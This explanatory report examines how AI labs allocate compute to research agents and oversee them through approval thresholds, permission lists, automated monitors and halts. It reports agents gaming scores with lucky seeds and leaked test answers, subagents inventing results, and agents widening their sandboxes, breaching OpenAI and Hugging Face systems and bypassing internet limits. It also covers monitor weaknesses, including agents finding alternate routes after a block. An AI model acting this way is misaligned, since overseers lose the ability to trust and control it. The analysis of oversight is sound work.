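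*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving an off-the-shelf model records of past experiments improved its predictions of new results without further training. The researchers collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each new change would improve a model or system. They compared the predicted ranking of these changes with the real one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across five settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a search limited to 24 experiments, such records increased the best improvement found by 15.8 percent.

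Prediction can therefore help labs get more out of each GPU-hour, but the model only predicts changes in a score that people have picked. Someone still has to decide whether that score is worth improving. The model also has to be trained on real experiments, and these records took about 172,000 GPU-hours to produce, as much as 150 early-code tests. In one part of the study, the model's predictions selected three experiments out of each 16. A team that always ran those three would be basing most of its choice on the model's predictions.

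### What the labs say about who chooses

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. This is the company's own account, and the closest supporting measurement is indirect. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It found that high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of output tokens, the words and parts of words a model produces.

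Fortune (2026) reported planning's share of agents' output as a minimal share of the work that researchers hand off, but these are different measures. Planning takes few words. An agent might write, "Repeat the early-code test at four times the size and drop the other five ideas," in about 20 tokens, while the code for the larger test might take 20,000. Planning would then make up about 0.1 percent of the agent's output, but if the researcher accepted the plan, the test could use thousands of GPU-hours.

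Agents may also make some choices during other phases. When an agent responds to a disappointing score by starting another run, nearly all of its output may be code, monitoring and analysis. The small share is consistent with this, but also with OpenAI's suggestion that people do almost all the planning. It would be more useful to know what fraction of GPU-hours went to experiments that agents proposed, and how often people turned those proposals down, but OpenAI's post gives neither figure.

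Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains much weaker at choosing goals. It says people are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Researchers often call this judgement "research taste".

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested part of this judgement on its own researchers' work. It picked 129 moments from January to March 2026 when a researcher had gone off on a detour while using Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November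 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64 percent.

The model may not choose better than researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If these two groups covered every research decision, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time in the first and 20 percent in the second, it would match the researchers overall only if about 68 percent of their decisions led to detours, like those in the first group.

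Anthropic presents the test mainly as a way to compare models over time. With 129 cases, chance could move each percentage by about eight points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge was also a Claude model and might share the other models' preferences. It had information only about where the researcher's path had led, because nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to its own detour.

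Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, avoided this last problem by running the experiments that models chose. In each of eight tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for every model. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with a limit of 40 H100 hours per attempt. *TasteVal* compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

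Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 GPU-hours to match what that expert achieved in 40. Claude Fable 5.1 was 1.68 times as efficient on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but the lower bound of its confidence interval was 0.76, so it may be no better than the experts.

The best models' efficiency at reaching a given result had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of compute used, doubled only about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and designed them to give quick, easily checked feedback, so the test doesn't measure how well models choose what to investigate.

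### Longer projects with a score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 study from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a whole research problem. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, a setup that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

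The conditions of the comparison favoured the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, while the researchers were adjusting old ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some abused this by picking lucky random seeds or working out test answers from changes in the score.

Their best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another promising one failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect a better implementation might have done more.

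In Wen and colleagues' experiments, people chose the problem and how to score the results. In the more successful runs, they also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches and made slower progress. But the researchers' judgement was an unreliable way to rule out directions, because agents succeeded in many that the researchers had expected to fail.

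*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August study from Anthropic, found no benefit from human direction. Chen and colleagues used agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten faults, including deception and flattery, out of small models. They also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults from 28 researchers experienced in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

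The researchers then started 30 runs from a human idea and let agents choose the direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The agents in both groups had read the same survey of published research, so the result shows only that a personal suggestion added little to what they could already read, not that human ideas are useless. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either.

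Each trial in this study took about 30 minutes on one GPU, so a poor first choice wasted little computing time. The same agents might need much more guidance if a single test took a week on a thousand GPUs. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on faults that appear only in long tasks, and suggest training models to predict which experiments will work.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) covers 153 runs by 18 models, on eight H200 GPUs each. The agents had to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. They started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps after more than eight days, closing 81.7 percent of the gap to the human record. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

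Almost all the models found similar ideas but treated the results differently. Weaker models often dropped an idea after one noisy test or a crash they had caused. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed. Claude Opus 5 set a new record for its run by retuning a setting in this way.

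An agent chose the experiments within each run, but people still decided which run got several more days of compute. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued only the most promising one. This selection also makes each model look more reliable than it is.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers instead of a numerical target. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits and GPU time for experiments. The unpublished papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were submissions to a leading conference, and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

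These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did well in Anthropic's August study. They handled the engineering without human help, apart from one bug in the software around the model. The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the reviewers' own early ideas. The agents then tested those hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of trying another approach.

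Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and might have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon reach runaway superintelligence by improving themselves. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, though that agent used up its credits in just over two days. The strongest models in Prime Intellect's runs were much less likely to drop ideas too early, so newer models might also do better on open questions.

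### How people can lose the choice without giving it up

Suppose the researcher asks an agent what to try after the early-code test, but makes the final decision herself. The agent lists 40 possible experiments, tries 12 on tiny models, drops nine of those, and sends her a page about the remaining three. She picks one. The lab would record that a person chose the experiment, which is true, but the agent had already ruled out 37 of the 40. If the best of those 37 failed because of a bug, she would have no reason to ask about it.

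This argument is about what could happen. None of the studies above measures how often an agent's shortlist changes which experiments people in a lab decide to run, but they provide evidence about the individual steps.

Agents already narrow the options. In the August study, each agent ranked a few candidate methods before every trial and wrote a short paper only about its first choice. That still left 1,601 papers, which would take about 267 hours to read at ten minutes each, so most people would look only at the top of the ranking. They might not find much variety there, since 98 percent of the methods for the flattery problem used the same basic approach.

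Agents can also reject a line of research for bad reasons. In one of the projects that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that no such method would work. One of the original authors called this inference "a huge leap". A research director who read only the agent's conclusion might never fund that idea again.

Summaries introduce further errors. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subordinate agents invented or misreported results. The main agent had been told to check their work and caught all five. But both main agents gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports, although the other reviewers were far more critical.

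None of this requires an agent to have aims of its own, and people do the same things. Research directors have always chosen from options their staff prepared, and researchers often leave failed experiments out of their papers. Agents could improve on this. Wen and colleagues point out that their agents recorded every failure by default. Chen and colleagues made each agent write its paper before it saw the result, so it couldn't invent a better reason for the experiment afterwards.

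A full record helps only if people use it. Researchers are also likely to have different blind spots, so one may rescue an idea that another has dismissed. A lab that relies on one model can lose this protection, because every copy may dismiss the idea for the same reason. The crowding in the April study makes this plausible, though the study did not test how the crowding affected human decisions.

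A team could check its agents' shortlists by running a random sample of the ideas they had dropped. If it set aside 5 percent of its 1,500 quarterly experiments, it could test 75 dropped ideas each quarter. If many did as well as the ideas the agents recommended, the team would know that the shortlists were leaving out good ideas. The sample would have to come from a complete list, including ideas the agents never tested, and the agents should not be able to edit that list. Wen and colleagues kept their important logs outside the agents' working environments to stop the agents from deleting them by accident.

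## What people approve, review and leave to automated monitors

People could test a random sample of the ideas their agents dropped, but they would learn little from this about the experiments the agents run. The most direct way to control those experiments would be to have a person approve every job before it starts.

### The arithmetic of reviewing every job

The Harvard cluster ran about 273,000 jobs a day in the records that Zheng and colleagues collected. Reviewing each job for one minute would take about 4,500 hours a day. Covering that every day, including weekends, would take nearly 800 full-time reviewers working normal weeks, or about one for every two users.

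The job count overstates the number of decisions because it treats every copy in a job array as a separate job, and a reviewer could approve a whole array at once. If each request started ten jobs on average, reviewing every request would still take 57 people on duty each day, which is a large department for a university computing centre.

In a one-minute review, a reviewer could check who requested GPUs, how many and for how long, but could hardly read the code or find out whether someone had run the same experiment last month. About a third of the agents' jobs finished within a minute, so reviewing them would take longer than running them.

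### Reviewing only the largest runs

A small number of jobs often use most of the GPU time, which makes review by size far cheaper. Detailed public records of this come from before research agents were in use. Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, analysed jobs from March to August 2023 on two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. The clusters, Kalos and Seren, had 4,704 GPUs between them. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, took most of their time:

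| Cluster and type of job | Share of GPU jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Kalos, pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% |
| Kalos, evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Seren, pretraining | 0.9% | 69.5% |

Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in the six months. Roughly 640 were for pretraining, or three or four a day. One person could have spent an hour reviewing each of these and covered 94 percent of the cluster's GPU time. Seren had about 32 pretraining jobs a day, enough to occupy four reviewers at an hour per job. Many of these jobs were probably restarts after a failure, which would need no new decision.

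But a job's size is a poor guide to its influence. Engineers at the Shanghai laboratory regularly evaluated partly trained models to decide how to continue pretraining. These evaluations typically needed fewer than four GPUs each, but they waited longest in the queue because the laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining. Someone who reviewed only the pretraining jobs on the Kalos cluster would have missed almost all the evaluations that guided them, even though those jobs used nearly all the GPU time.

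The test of early code has the same problem. Each of its training jobs needs eight GPUs, so a rule that sends jobs of 100 GPUs or more to a reviewer would not apply to any of them. If an agent's mistake in the scoring program favoured models trained on more code, the lab could adopt a worse recipe for a run on thousands of GPUs, and the person who approved that run would have seen only a good score.

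Two measures can reduce this risk with fairly little effort. The approver of a large run can ask to see the small experiments behind it, including the failed ones. The lab can also require approval for changes to a shared scoring program, since one change can affect thousands of later evaluations that nobody will review one by one.

### Limits, thresholds and permission lists

A limit on GPU-hours lets an agent run any jobs until it reaches the limit. A researcher who gives her agent 2,000 GPU-hours makes one decision instead of dozens and knows the most she can lose, but she doesn't know what the agent will run.

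An approval point pauses work where the stakes rise until a person agrees that it may continue. LinkedIn's engineers have one before full training begins. A lab could instead set a threshold in GPU-hours, but it has to decide which hours to count together. If any job above 1,000 GPU-hours needs approval, an agent can submit ten jobs of 900 and use 9,000 without asking anyone. Counting the total for each research question over a week would close this gap, provided the agent can't relabel its jobs as belonging to another question.

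Permission lists cover actions that GPU-hours don't measure. Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that organisations report which actions their AI systems may take and what human review each one needs. Their examples include changing production code, starting training runs, releasing models and opening sensitive data. Such a list describes a company's policy, so it would have to be compared with records of what agents actually did. For the researcher's agent, a list might look like this:

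| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Read logs and past results | Always allowed |
| Run a trial on one GPU for up to 30 minutes | Allowed within the budget |
| Cancel its own jobs | Allowed, with a recorded reason |
| Start a run of more than 500 GPU-hours | The researcher must approve |
| Change the shared scoring program | A second person must approve |
| Raise its own quota or priority class | Never allowed |

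*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system of this kind for scientific computing. Its agents can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. By default, the user must confirm each workflow before an agent submits it. A workflow is a set of linked jobs, so one confirmation can cover a great deal of computing. Agents must also ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, because they might otherwise change their own permission settings. This is a realistic concern, since Zheng and colleagues saw agents at Harvard widen their own sandboxes.

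PegasusAI Studio users can switch to an "autopilot" setting, which lets the agent act without confirmation. A user who tires of approving actions can therefore stop doing so, unless the lab removes that option. When their agent ignored a written instruction, Safdar and Saadeldin found that the most important rules belong in software the agent can't change.

### Anthropic's monitors

Most of what an agent does falls below any sensible approval threshold. Labs leave these actions to automated monitors, programs that check agents' behaviour and are often AI models themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes figures for the company's own monitors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the three measures are coverage (how much agent activity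 the monitors check), latency (how long they take) and escalation rate (how often they pass a case on).

Anthropic uses two kinds of monitor. An online monitor checks every action on the company's most-used internal platform before the action takes effect, usually within seconds. An offline monitor later reads transcripts, the records of what agents wrote and did. Mint gives the numbers for August:

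| Stage | Reported figure | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Online monitor checks a decision | More than 1 billion in the month | At least 32 million a day |
| Online monitor blocks it | One in 47,000 | About 21,000 in the month |
| Offline monitor flags a transcript for more automated review | About 100,000 a week | One or two in every thousand |
| A person receives the case | About 50 a week | One in 2,000 of those flagged |

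From these figures, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People would then read at most one in a million. The estimate is rough, because a billion decisions a month would average only two to five per transcript. That seems low for a work session, so the two monitors may count or cover different things.

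At half an hour each, reviewing fifty cases a week would take one person only about three days. Reviewing a hundred times as many would take about 60 people, far fewer than Harvard would need to spend one minute checking every job. The number of cases that people review therefore depends partly on how much review Anthropic wants to pay for, as well as on the volume of agent activity.

The low block rate means that the online monitor rarely interrupts work. This is useful, because researchers would soon look for ways around a monitor that stopped one action in fifty. But the rate doesn't show that agents rarely do anything wrong. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in each experiment, most of them as minor as opening a file, and one experiment in a hundred contains a single action that should be blocked. A perfect monitor would block one action in 50,000, which is close to Anthropic's rate.

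The block rate also doesn't show how accurate the monitor is. Suppose agents took 30,000 actions in August that Anthropic's staff would have wanted to stop. The monitor caught 70 percent of them if all 21,000 blocks were correct, but only 7 percent if one block in ten was correct. Anthropic would have reported the same block rate in either case. Blocking an action also may not end the attempt. Pistillo and colleagues point out that such monitors generally stop a single action, after which the agent can look for another way to do the same thing.

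Planting known faults gives a better measure of accuracy. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has inserted failures of varying severity into records of real agent work to see what monitoring tools from Anthropic and OpenAI would miss. According to the report, nobody has published a similar test of the people who review the cases that monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review or the AI summaries that precede it.

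Even an accurate monitor would do little to control which experiments agents run. Anthropic's monitors look for potentially harmful behaviour, not for an agent that uses 10,000 GPU-hours on a dull idea within its budget.

### Speed and cost of monitoring

Human review often comes too late to save compute. Anthropic says the review almost always happens within a week of the transcript, and a 24-hour training run will usually have finished by then. The review can still change what the agent does next.

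OpenAI was faster in one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. A run on 1,000 GPUs would have used 2,500 GPU-hours in that time. Review would take much longer if one incident produced many flags. At 50 a week, people would need nearly two years to clear 5,000, though a lab would presumably add reviewers or shut the agents down long before then.

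Screening actions before they take effect avoids some of this delay. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (June 2026) described both Anthropic and OpenAI as monitoring sessions after they had ended. OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic and took about 30 minutes. Anthropic's staff read around 30 summaries a week. By August, Anthropic reported screening every action on its main platform in advance, while the number of cases its staff received had risen only to about 50.

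Monitoring also uses compute that could go to experiments. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 of model output a day at customer prices, according to the company's later update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. If a monitor cost a twentieth as much as the agents it monitored, it would add $120 a day for that researcher, enough to rent an H100 for 60 hours. The real fraction could be much higher or lower, depending on how large the monitoring model is, how much of each transcript it reads, and whether a cheap first check can rule out most cases before an expensive model reviews the rest.

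### How often people step in

Pistillo and colleagues calculate that less than 0.01 percent of agent activity at OpenAI and Anthropic gets a dedicated safety review by a person. That figure doesn't count the activity researchers see when they watch and correct their own agents during the day.

Everyday supervision is much more common. OpenAI counted human interventions in over half of its agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks, based on six months of its researchers' work. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out sessions whose results were uncertain. An intervention could be anything from fixing a file name to rejecting the whole approach, so the figure shows that people were paying attention but doesn't measure how much they changed the work.

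People are stepping in less as agents improve. In its later update, OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate without help rose between March and October from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of this length, and from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours. These figures don't give the rate of intervention, because the remaining tasks include both failures and successes that needed help.

Agents working on their own succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 35 percent of the time at launching them. This difference matters for allocation because launching a run commits GPUs. At the moment, the person who helps an agent start a run can also ask whether it is worth starting. If agents become as reliable at launching runs as they are at monitoring them, they will no longer need that person's technical help, and the lab will need an approval step if it wants her to keep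 making that judgement.

Requiring approval would slow the work. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up a median of 30 percent of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months, so they are unlikely to welcome a rule that makes them wait for permission.

### Approval by habit

A researcher with four agents, each asking for permission every ten minutes, would receive 192 requests in an eight-hour day. Spending a minute on each would take her more than three hours. She would probably start approving familiar-looking requests at a glance, and one of those might be for 800 GPUs instead of eight.

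Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestion over other evidence. It differs from fatigue, because even a well-rested reviewer can trust an agent too much after it has been right a hundred times. Both can lead to the same record of a person approving everything.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, reviews several earlier studies. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between approving actions by hand, which was burdensome, and letting a language model decide. Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated day of agent actions, to compare approving each action, automated review, and rules that users wrote in advance. People may be more careful with a lab's GPUs than they are in a simulation. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cites evidence that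 a person had explicitly approved most of the actions in which agents went too far. This is a serious weakness in approval as a safeguard, though the evidence doesn't show how often people approve requests in general.

The agent's own account of its work can also weaken a review. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a typical AI developer, which they modeled on public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One weakness they identified is that a reviewer reads the agent's explanation together with its code and tends to accept the stated intention. Their method identifies ways oversight could fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

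A lab could reduce this effect by having each request for more GPUs open with the question, the cost, the raw scores and the jobs that would have to wait, and end with the agent's argument. Combining small requests would also help, because a person can consider five proposals a day much more carefully than 192.

Planting flawed proposals among the real ones would show whether reviewers were still paying attention. Pistillo and colleagues suggest doing this and counting how many the reviewers reject. They point to US airport security, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. A lab might plant a request to repeat a finished experiment, or one that asks for ten times the GPUs it needs. If reviewers approved eight out of ten such requests, their approval of the real ones would be weak evidence that those were sound. Reviewers might miss even more in their ordinary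 work, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

### Formal authority and real influence

Pistillo and colleagues accept that people at the labs still set research priorities and authorise major steps such as releasing a model. They worry that people could formally keep this role while no longer understanding which goals the agents are pursuing and why.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that people could lose influence over whole societies without any AI system seizing power. People could still hold formal authority long after they had lost that influence. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and that need would weaken as AI systems took over the work.

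In a lab, the argument might apply to a research director who signs the compute plan every quarter, as she always has. Agents now write the proposals, run the supporting experiments and summarise the results, while automated monitors select the few cases that her staff review. She used to depend on researchers who could tell her that a plan was foolish, or refuse to work on it. With fewer of them involved, she hears fewer objections and knows less about the work herself, so although she can still reject a plan, she rarely has grounds to.

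Large organisations normally work by setting rules and reviewing exceptions. A finance director who sets spending limits and looks at unusual payments is still considered in control, even though she doesn't approve every small purchase. Well before agents could run experiments, OpenAI's chief scientist divided compute among teams without choosing every experiment.

This reply is convincing about the number of decisions, since reviewing every job was never realistic. It is less convincing about how exceptions reach the people in charge. In a well-run company, an auditor doesn't share the accountant's interests or habits of thought. But a monitor built from the same kind of model as the agent may share its blind spots, as Pistillo and colleagues note. The same mistake could then go uncaught in the work, the check and the summary.

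An organisation that grants exceptions also needs someone who can withdraw them. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warned that permission exceptions pile up and that staff trim monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They found a named role that can allow temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no named role that can reverse that decision. Each company may well have given someone that power without saying so publicly.

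## What happened when labs restricted agent experiments

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their agents' experiments in 2026, so someone at each company can evidently order a halt. These halts are the best public evidence on two of the tests of control: whether people can stop experiments, and whether stopping them changes the outcome. OpenAI also published figures on where the GPUs went next.

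### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running for research compromised the company's infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On July 20, after discovering the breach of its infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service for training, which gives agents separate environments for running code. It then restored the service with significant extra restrictions.

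The shutdown mainly affected reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Many of these tasks can't continue without somewhere for the model to run code. RL compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work for the restored service.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes how staff reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned RL run waited longer. That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

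Taken literally, the two-week pause did not cover the model behind the attack, which OpenAI identified as an internal research model it had never meant to release. The broader measures, such as shutting down the container service, did apply to such models. A lab that restricts only the models it plans to release can therefore miss the experiments that caused the problem.

OpenAI restricted Astra further on August 7, when early evidence suggested that it might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI's term for the ability to attack well-protected systems without human guidance. Astra could then run only in higher-security research environments. Many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them there, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work.

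### Where the GPUs went

In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent in the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall. OpenAI did not publish the number of GPUs, but the relative sizes of the two allocations can be calculated from these percentages.

The steps below are arithmetic, not figures from OpenAI. Suppose the analysed workloads had 100 GPUs before the rule, and Astra had A of them:

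- Astra lost 0.592 × A.
- Other models gained 0.172 × (100 − A).
- The gain was 85 percent of the loss, so 0.172 × (100 − A) = 0.85 × 0.592 × A.
- This gives A = 17.2 ÷ 0.675, or about 25.5.

| Arithmetic, per 100 GPUs | Before the rule | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Astra therefore had about a quarter of the allocation, and the total fell by only about 2 percent. The rounding in "about 85 percent" makes little difference. The total would have fallen by 3.2 percent if the true figure were 80 percent, and by 1.4 percent if it were 90 percent.

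Astra lost more than half of its GPUs under the rule, but compute moved to other models and the total in use barely fell. OpenAI calls the pattern "consistent with substitution" and mentions reports that researchers found other uses for compute they could no longer put toward restricted work.

On a busy cluster, this can happen without anyone planning it, because the scheduler fills the free GPUs with other waiting jobs. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the replacement jobs came from agents.

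Research may have slowed even though the GPUs stayed full. Researchers had been free to use the other models before August 7 and had chosen Astra for a quarter of the allocation, so the replacement experiments were probably worth less to them. If the rule kept Astra inside secure environments, it achieved OpenAI's aim regardless of what happened to the spare GPUs.

Displacement is a bigger problem for a rule meant to slow a lab down. To reduce total use by the full 15 GPUs in the example, executives would also have to cut the teams' quotas by 15 GPUs. The July shutdown reduced RL compute much more because it affected a service that many models needed, although some of the freed GPUs may have been used outside RL.

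These figures cover one company, one week and selected workloads, and the starting point was unusual. The July shutdown had already reduced RL, and between July 20 and August 6, most of Astra's GPU allocation went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. Part of the 59.2 percent fall could have come from those tests finishing. Some of the increase for other models could have come from teams recovering from the shutdown, which would have happened without the new rule. The figures also don't show whether the missing 2.3 GPUs were idle or doing other work.

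### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic also had incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, August 31, 2026) describes the response. The company paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It also paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks together with the tools and scoring program that a model trains with.

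By the end of August, most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still on hold until a person could review them, and others until an improved monitor was ready.

OpenAI's August rule restricted a model, while Anthropic restricted environments. A training run can use many environments, so a run might continue on the safer ones with the same number of GPUs. Anthropic gives no GPU figures, so it is unclear whether its compute moved as OpenAI's did.

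On August 14, Anthropic said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is compatible with pausing some environments, because the models can keep training in others.

Anthropic had also intervened twice earlier in the year. In February, staff noticed signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to earn high scores without doing its tasks properly. They returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments. The compute used in those three days could not be recovered.

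In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Its teams had been creating environments faster than its systems could check them, and a person had to judge each one that the checks flagged. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and scores that a model could cheat. It returned these environments to use only after someone had fixed them.

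The April freeze dealt with the same problem as an overloaded approval queue, where reviewers cannot keep up with new work. Anthropic stopped new work from arriving until its reviewers had caught up, and rebuilt the review process in the meantime.

### From a warning to a halt

Outsiders helped uncover the summer's incidents. OpenAI's July halt came after the attack on Hugging Face was disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was not monitoring every training run that used tools. Anthropic began its own investigation because of OpenAI's disclosures, and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another incident from its tests of a Claude model.

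By September, OpenAI's monitoring had improved. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, and a monitor caught it. The timings match the slow halt at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues described.

Stopping the run went less well. Under a rule from August, the system sends its most serious alerts to OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's post, the teams are responsible for it.

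In September, the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped at all. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, someone had to stop it by hand, which took two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, even though the limit was 30 minutes. People had the authority and the means to stop the run throughout, but didn't act promptly.

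OpenAI has since built a central stop system called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report from November, each research job has its own identifier, and the software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before the model produces a response. Once a person or a monitor has stopped the job, Control Room refuses permission, so the model can produce nothing more. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all the models that depend on it until it works again.

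A halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores each permission for a short time. A run on 1,000 GPUs would use about 10 GPU-hours before stopping, compared with 2,500 during a delay as long as September's. But the 35 seconds start only after the decision to intervene, and in September most of the delay seems to have come before that decision. Letting a monitor order the halt avoids this delay, but it also stops some sound experiments by mistake.

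Control Room could also make it harder for an agent to restart a cancelled experiment under another name. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. How much this helps depends on who approves the safety cases and how carefully they read them.

Cutting off a model's responses would probably do little to stop an ordinary training job. The six small runs in the early-code test, for instance, don't need responses from a finished model, so someone would have to cancel them through the scheduler.

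### The decision to restart

After stopping the September run, OpenAI decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It also abandoned the model from that run, even though the training had already been correctly penalising the behaviour.

This pause gave researchers less room to shift work elsewhere than the August rule did, because they couldn't switch from Astra to another of the most capable models. They could still use weaker models or run jobs without tools. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on where the compute went this time.

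OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of these models on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports an 11-day pause, counted from the day of the incident. According to the Los Angeles Times, the wider halt began hours after a disclosure on September 25, so most of the affected work may have stopped for only about six days.

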